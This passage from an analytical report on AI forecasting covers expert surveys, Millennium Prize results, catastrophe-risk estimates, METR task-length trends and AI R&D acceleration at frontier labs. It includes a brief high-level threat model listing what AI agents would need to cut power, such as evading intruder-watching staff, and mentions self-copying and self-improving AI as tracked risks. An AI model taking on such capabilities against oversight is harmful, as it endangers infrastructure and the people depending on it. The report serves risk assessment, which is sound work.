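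The best-known question is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, made in August and September 2025, of the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the other six. The median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

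AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within about 15 months of the survey. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 8 September 2026, gives a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the 17-million-line proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

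How badly the panel did depends on the rule for settling the question. The rule requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. The institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) shows that the prizes were still unclaimed in December 2026. The table gives the Brier scores for the median expert's forecasts under three assumptions.

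| What counts as solved | Score for 10% by 2027 | Score for 20% by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that passes checking | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Recognition after two years | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Recognition after seven years | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The 10% for 2027 will probably score very well under the actual rule, but anyone who took it as a forecast of what AI could do was badly misled. Only some panellists had the rule in mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only 2% because a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. Experts who gave low figures tended to say that the problems needed deep new ideas, or that mathematicians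 had solved only one in 25 years.

OpenAI tried its model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In a later LEAP wave, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026, as Williams reports, but the Riemann proof came before the year ended.

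The forecasts that missed all underestimated AI progress, partly because underestimates can be detected sooner. A forecast that AI will reach some level by 2030 can turn out too slow in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030. LEAP's forecasts for driverless cars may yet prove too high. The median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024, while Mayland, who gave more weight to regulation and manufacturing, expected 2.2%.

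In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones, and some of the forecasts have since proved too late and others too early. The typical forecast for writing a good high-school history essay was about 2026, but chatbots could do it by the end of 2022. The typical forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was about 2022, but no robot could do that then. Forecasters in the foresight surveys and the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about physical technology.

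### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI

A ministry that doesn't know how fast AI will improve can ask for forecasts under several assumptions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three states that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
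- **Moderate:** it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid:** it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how many people use it. Respondents then forecast the American economy, first without a scenario and then under each one. Without a scenario, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. Under the rapid scenario, experts expected growth of around 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or about 10 million lost jobs.

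The experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better measurements of AI would therefore settle only part of the argument about jobs. The rest depends on how firms, workers and governments respond, so another panel of engineers would not settle it.

Wave 9 of LEAP, in May and June 2026, covered major risks and used a slow and a rapid scenario. One question defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under each scenario. The figures that don't assume a scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

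| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | No scenario attached | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

These numbers fit together reasonably well. Suppose for simplicity that progress will be either slow or rapid, and call the chance of rapid progress w. The figures for 2050 then give

2% = 5% × w + 1% × (1 − w), so w = 25%,

and the figures for 2030 give 24%. A moderate scenario with a risk somewhere in between would lower both. Consistency is not accuracy, though. People who have just read a description of superhuman machines may overrate what would follow from them, as the experiments on imagining outcomes suggest, and no one will be able to score the panel on an event this rare.

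Other questions in the wave are more useful for the next few years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 at 62%. If such an event happens, experts gave it a one in four chance of coming by 2031. That implies roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

by 2031. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

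The cybercrime forecasts are the easiest to check, because the FBI publishes reported losses every year. Those losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year.

| Year | Expert median, slow progress | Expert median, rapid progress | Growth continues at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
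| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even the forecast for rapid AI progress puts fraud losses below the recent trend by 2031. Growth may well slow, and the trend covers only three years. But the panel expects AI to help fraudsters, so it should explain why it forecasts slower growth. Experts did give a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in the rapid case.

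In another wave 9 question, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the models had already been released. As with the Arup fraud, an official who checked only whether the forecast had come true would miss a very similar event.

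Wave 10 covered benefits, and forecasts again differed widely between scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Sceptics on the panel replied that these diseases persist because of poverty and weak health systems, which new treatments alone do not fix.

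AI models now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard where several models give weekly estimates of the chance of catastrophes, including under faster or slower AI progress. Using models avoids expert fatigue, but the forecasts still lack outcomes to score them against.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

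The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey with a much shorter horizon, asking people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the site's staff and the group behind *AI 2027*. The 421 respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and social media, so they were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10%.

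| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

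The median forecasts were good for predictions made a year ahead, except that they underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points and the OSWorld score by less. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI suspects that some ignored the existing trend on Cybench. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The match on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards, which made the combined forecast almost exactly right.

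Forecasts about the world outside the laboratory were worse. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times. Of the optional ranges that respondents thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, only 58% did so for revenue, compared with 70% to 87% for the five tests.

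Respondents made the opposite mistake about the public. They follow AI closely and seem to have assumed that other people soon would too. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The results also gave little indication of whose long-term views to trust. People who expected machines to outdo humans by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

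### Biological risk

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and both happened. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which also happened. These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before the end of the year, so nobody could settle that question.

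A company's rating is hard to forecast because it depends on the company's caution as well as the model's capability. When OpenAI first applied the high rating in July 2025, it said it was acting as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

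Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. In a Forecasting Research Institute study published in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most experts did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached that standard in April 2025, a few months after they had answered. Epoch AI describes the superforecasters and biologists as having "drastically" underestimated how much help AI could give.

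The experts had treated the 1.5% as an estimate for some later decade, but by their own reasoning it already applied. A panel can therefore misjudge a near-term danger fivefold just by getting the dates wrong, even if it is right about how dangerous the technology would be. The median expert's estimate fell back to 0.4% if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers protected their models against misuse.

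Events have contradicted the experts' predicted date for the test result, but the study does not show that the risk had risen fivefold. Doing well on a written test is weaker evidence of risk than helping someone in a real laboratory, and it would take many decades of records to tell whether 0.3% or 1.5% is the more accurate estimate.

### How the wording changes the answer

In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation.

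| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but the dates by which respondents gave each an even chance are 69 years apart. One likely reason is that the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and asked people to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing that job gives a respondent a concrete obstacle to consider, just as doctors who saw a longer list of diagnoses gave more weight to the alternatives.

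The form of the answer also affects forecasts. Researchers who named the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening gave forecasts that implied earlier dates than those who estimated its chance of happening by a fixed year.

The 10% column matters most for screening. In 2023, a ministry looking for scenarios with at least a 10% chance of happening within four years would have listed full automation based on the first answer but not the second. Neither answer was stable, as the dates for a 50% chance had been 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

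LEAP's organisers made a different kind of wording mistake. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the experts had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Experts with very different beliefs could give the same forecast.

Two experts can both answer 20% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid. The other sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and expects that otherwise nobody will. The average answer therefore doesn't reveal the average probability of rapid progress. A panelist could also vote for "rapid" because that scenario fitted better than the other two, even if parts of it had not come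 true.

After readers, including the blogger titotal, pointed this out, the institute reworded the result as a share of the panel. The 23% is close to the rough figure of 25% implied by the risk forecasts, so the misreading may not have been far from what the experts believed. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities directly and found that the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. That leaves nearly 39% for slow progress, well above LEAP's 28%, though the respondents were different people.

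LEAP's organisers worded a later question, in wave 8, more carefully. They defined artificial general intelligence as a system on sale that outperforms a highly skilled professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. They asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the likely year if so. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a middle year of 2050.

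The year 2050 is easy to misquote as the experts' even-chance date, because it assumes that the panel will eventually agree. Experts gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. They gave a 75% chance that any agreement would come by 2065, so the chance by then is 0.8 × 75% = 60%. Interpolating between the two puts the even-chance date at about 2057. Panellists may also be slow to admit that a system meets the definition, so the vote could come well after the system does.

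## Checking a scenario against measured capabilities and trends

Some disagreements about what AI will do are really about what it can do now, and tests can partly settle these. A screener can list the capabilities a scenario needs, find a test for each, mark the tests that existing systems pass, and extrapolate the trend for the rest. This method relies less on opinion than surveys and tournaments do, although someone still has to choose the tests and decide what counts as passing.

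### Listing what a scenario needs

For the fear that AI agents will break into an electricity company and cut off the power, the list might look like this.

| The agents must be able to | Possible test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit software flaws | Hacking competitions such as Cybench | Best score of 82% at the end of 2025 |
| Finish jobs that take a person days | METR's measure of task length | 12 hours, at even odds, in February 2026 |
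| Operate a utility's control equipment | A trial on a replica of the network | Few testers have a replica, and they may keep the results secret |
| Avoid the staff who watch for intruders | A mock attack on live defenders | Varies from one utility to the next |

The attack becomes feasible only when the last missing capability arrives. If the same improvements in AI would bring several of the missing capabilities, multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent would be wrong. The attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, which no test covers.

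Like threatcasting, a list drawn from one story can miss other routes to the same harm.

Engineers have a standard scale for the middle of this process, called technology readiness levels, which NASA began developing in the 1970s and which now has nine levels. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 3, a laboratory experiment shows that the idea works. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in real operations. An assessor in 2018 might have put voice cloning at 8 and live face cloning at 3 or 4.

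The technology readiness scale suits a rocket engine, which has one purpose. A general-purpose AI model has thousands, and may be at level 9 for drafting emails and level 4 for running a substation. Adapting it to a new use can take a paragraph of instructions instead of years of engineering, so an assessor may see no intermediate prototypes. In 2021 Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggested plotting readiness against generality, because a system ready for a narrow job may be far from ready for a broad one.

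Readiness is also a useful test only if the user needs the technology to be reliable. A thief with a list of ten thousand companies can use software that fails 49 times in 50, though a bank can't.

### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

AI companies have to screen scenarios too, because they can't test every model for every danger. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it met all five criteria below. The last two columns show how the criteria apply to the two running examples.

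| Criterion | Meaning | Video-call fraud | Power cut by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal route from advanced AI to the harm | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No; Arup lost $25 million | Only if it is long and widespread |
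| Net new | Not possible at that scale or cost, or for that attacker, with the tools of about 2021 | Doubtful, since forged emails already worked | Not for state hackers, who cut power in Ukraine in 2015; yes for a novice |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or nobody can reverse it | Often, once the money has moved | Yes |

Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI listed others, such as AI that copies itself without permission, for further research.

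The plausibility requirement is easy to meet here, as it usually is, because one believable route is enough. Severity accounts for most exclusions, including nearly everything that a fraud squad or a bank worries about. A ministry could keep the five headings but would need a much lower threshold for harm.

The measurability criterion has a practical purpose, since a company can't tie a safeguard to a level of capability it can't detect. But it also excludes dangers that can't be measured, however likely or serious they are. If nobody has a good test for AI that slowly weakens people's trust in one another, for example, that scenario is left off the list. A second list of severe scenarios that have no test would at least show which tests to develop next.

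### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is the growth in task length, also called the time horizon. METR measures time horizons by giving models a large set of tasks that people have also completed (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, while the LEAP panel's question uses 80%. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates for several leading models.

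| Model | Released | Length of task at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a scenario needs AI that can do a job that takes a person a month, or about 167 hours. That is 3.8 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so a screener would expect such AI in March 2027 at the faster rate and in February 2028 at the slower one. AI that could do the job reliably would come later.

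The method is robust to some errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 12-hour estimate might be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by about four months at the recent rate.

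However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easier range, and the faster rise since then lies beyond it, so the table may understate how much progress has sped up.

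### Dating automated coding in three ways

Extrapolating a trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows what level the trend has to reach. To forecast when an automated coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project had to guess how long a task such a system must handle. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in spring 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that task length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He assumed that the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, so that change alone brought his forecast forward by about six months.

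By August the AI Futures Project had doubts about relying on this measure, partly because no finite length may be enough. It added two other methods. One starts from company revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many tests. The other, which the group trusted most, starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

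months left = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that marks an automated coder, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives other dates.

| Change | Months left from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
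| Today's uplift is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.6 months, as those surveys imply | 15 | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible | 45 | Spring 2030 |

The three full methods gave similar dates, but this is weak confirmation because the same few people chose the inputs to all of them. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift figures. All three methods feed into one larger model with a shared forecast of computing power and software progress, so an error in that forecast would move every date in the same direction.

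Agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams each chose one method's inputs without knowing what the others had found.

### When the trend breaks

A trend can change quickly enough to make a screener's checklist outdated. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A screener's correct judgment in July 2025 that such mathematics was out of reach would no longer have held 14 months later. The test is also now nearly useless for tracking progress, because a perfect score is only 2.4 points higher.

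Indices that combine many tests saturate more slowly than single tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

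METR has since looked for acceleration inside one company, Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward in November. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

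When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than its rivals do. If the first explanation is correct, some of the acceleration would not be real.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested another possible explanation, that Anthropic may have gone through the same speedup as OpenAI, but later. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that change came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's scores kept rising at the same rate. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a similar amount.

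If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its rate of progress should now hold steady, as OpenAI's did. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising in 2027. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though it accepts that other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour Anthropic's staff would have to supply for progress to go twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If computing power supplied half of past progress and keeps growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Improving software takes both labour and computer time for experiments. In a simple model where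 the two matter equally and computer time grows as before, tripling the rate of software improvement takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit. But in METR's early-2025 trial, programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. METR (2026) reported that newer tools did speed people up, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Programmers who expected a large benefit were less willing to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Estimates for 2026 run from 1.04 times, for outside programmers in a trial, to 12 times, for Anthropic's own staff using unreleased models. No one has measured both groups in the same way.

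OpenAI's data show a sharper break. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in nine months than in the previous four years.

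gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation than AI improving itself. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. A model in about March 2026 then brought together two years of human research, and larger models followed quickly because the computers were already there. On this account the old trend was unusually slow and the new one is partly catching up, so a screener should not extend the new slope for long.

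Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while two broader indices of capability did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A scenario that depends on what AI can do should be checked against the broader indices, with loss as an early warning.

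### What tests leave out

Models are easiest to train and to test on work whose answers a computer can check, so scores rise fastest on the work that is easiest to measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's task-length measure with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

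Companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding for the software that runs finished models. The 46% suggests that AI has about an even chance of completing two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's real work. In February, METR had measured about an even chance at 12-hour tasks for an older model, using its own set of tasks.

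The gap is wider for reliable work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' data with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which implied that by September AI should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. He found this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation, but METR's measured figure of 3.1 hours in May was still about 15 times OpenAI's.

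Naam's critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks people give an agent can't be done by anyone, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and never reach the 80% threshold. A fair comparison would need people to attempt the same tasks. Until someone makes that comparison, a screener could treat the test result as the earliest date and the workplace result as a guide to when the ability becomes dependable.

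Secrecy about unreleased models tends to make outsiders notice a change in the trend later than the company developing them does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that one was unusually good and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. Data on the unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain.

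People screening a scenario may also see a simplified version of a company's evidence. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version in which the central estimate was just under two and the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

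Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. But most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing, so other researchers can't check the conclusion. A government or an auditor bound to secrecy could ask to see the full version.

### From capability to use

Even a perfect test of AI's capabilities wouldn't show how people will use them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast the effects appear. Two of them made this argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

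Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cuts the first stage to one year, the total falls from twelve years to nine, and even instant discovery would leave eight. A scenario in which AI cures most diseases by 2029 would therefore fail this check, because the trials would not finish in time, however well AI scores on biology tests. Kapoor and colleagues add that regulators could change this, for instance by accepting more testing by computer simulation. A screener should estimate the length of the slow step separately and ask who has the power to shorten it.

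In the old foresight surveys, experts often underestimated how long a working technology would take to come into general use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly says that although its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments with AI, overall progress would probably not keep up with those increases, because research has many bottlenecks and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

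There is also evidence that adoption can be very fast. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Revenue doesn't measure how much a tool changes people's work, but firms seldom spend that much on something they have not started to use. Security agencies reported in autumn 2026 that criminals had also adopted AI agents quickly.

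The difference seems to be how many people have to agree. A programmer can start using a coding agent in an afternoon, and a thief needs nobody's permission, but a new drug needs patients, doctors, a regulator and someone to pay for it. The date when AI can do something is a fair estimate of when someone will use it that way if few people have to agree, but if many do, that use will come later.

AI research is the hardest case to assess. The companies that build AI are also its most eager users, so few outside institutions stand in the way of adoption. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that success on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended research, and point to a trial in which expert reviewers firmly rejected papers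 written by AI agents. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't yet see how METR would answer these doubts.
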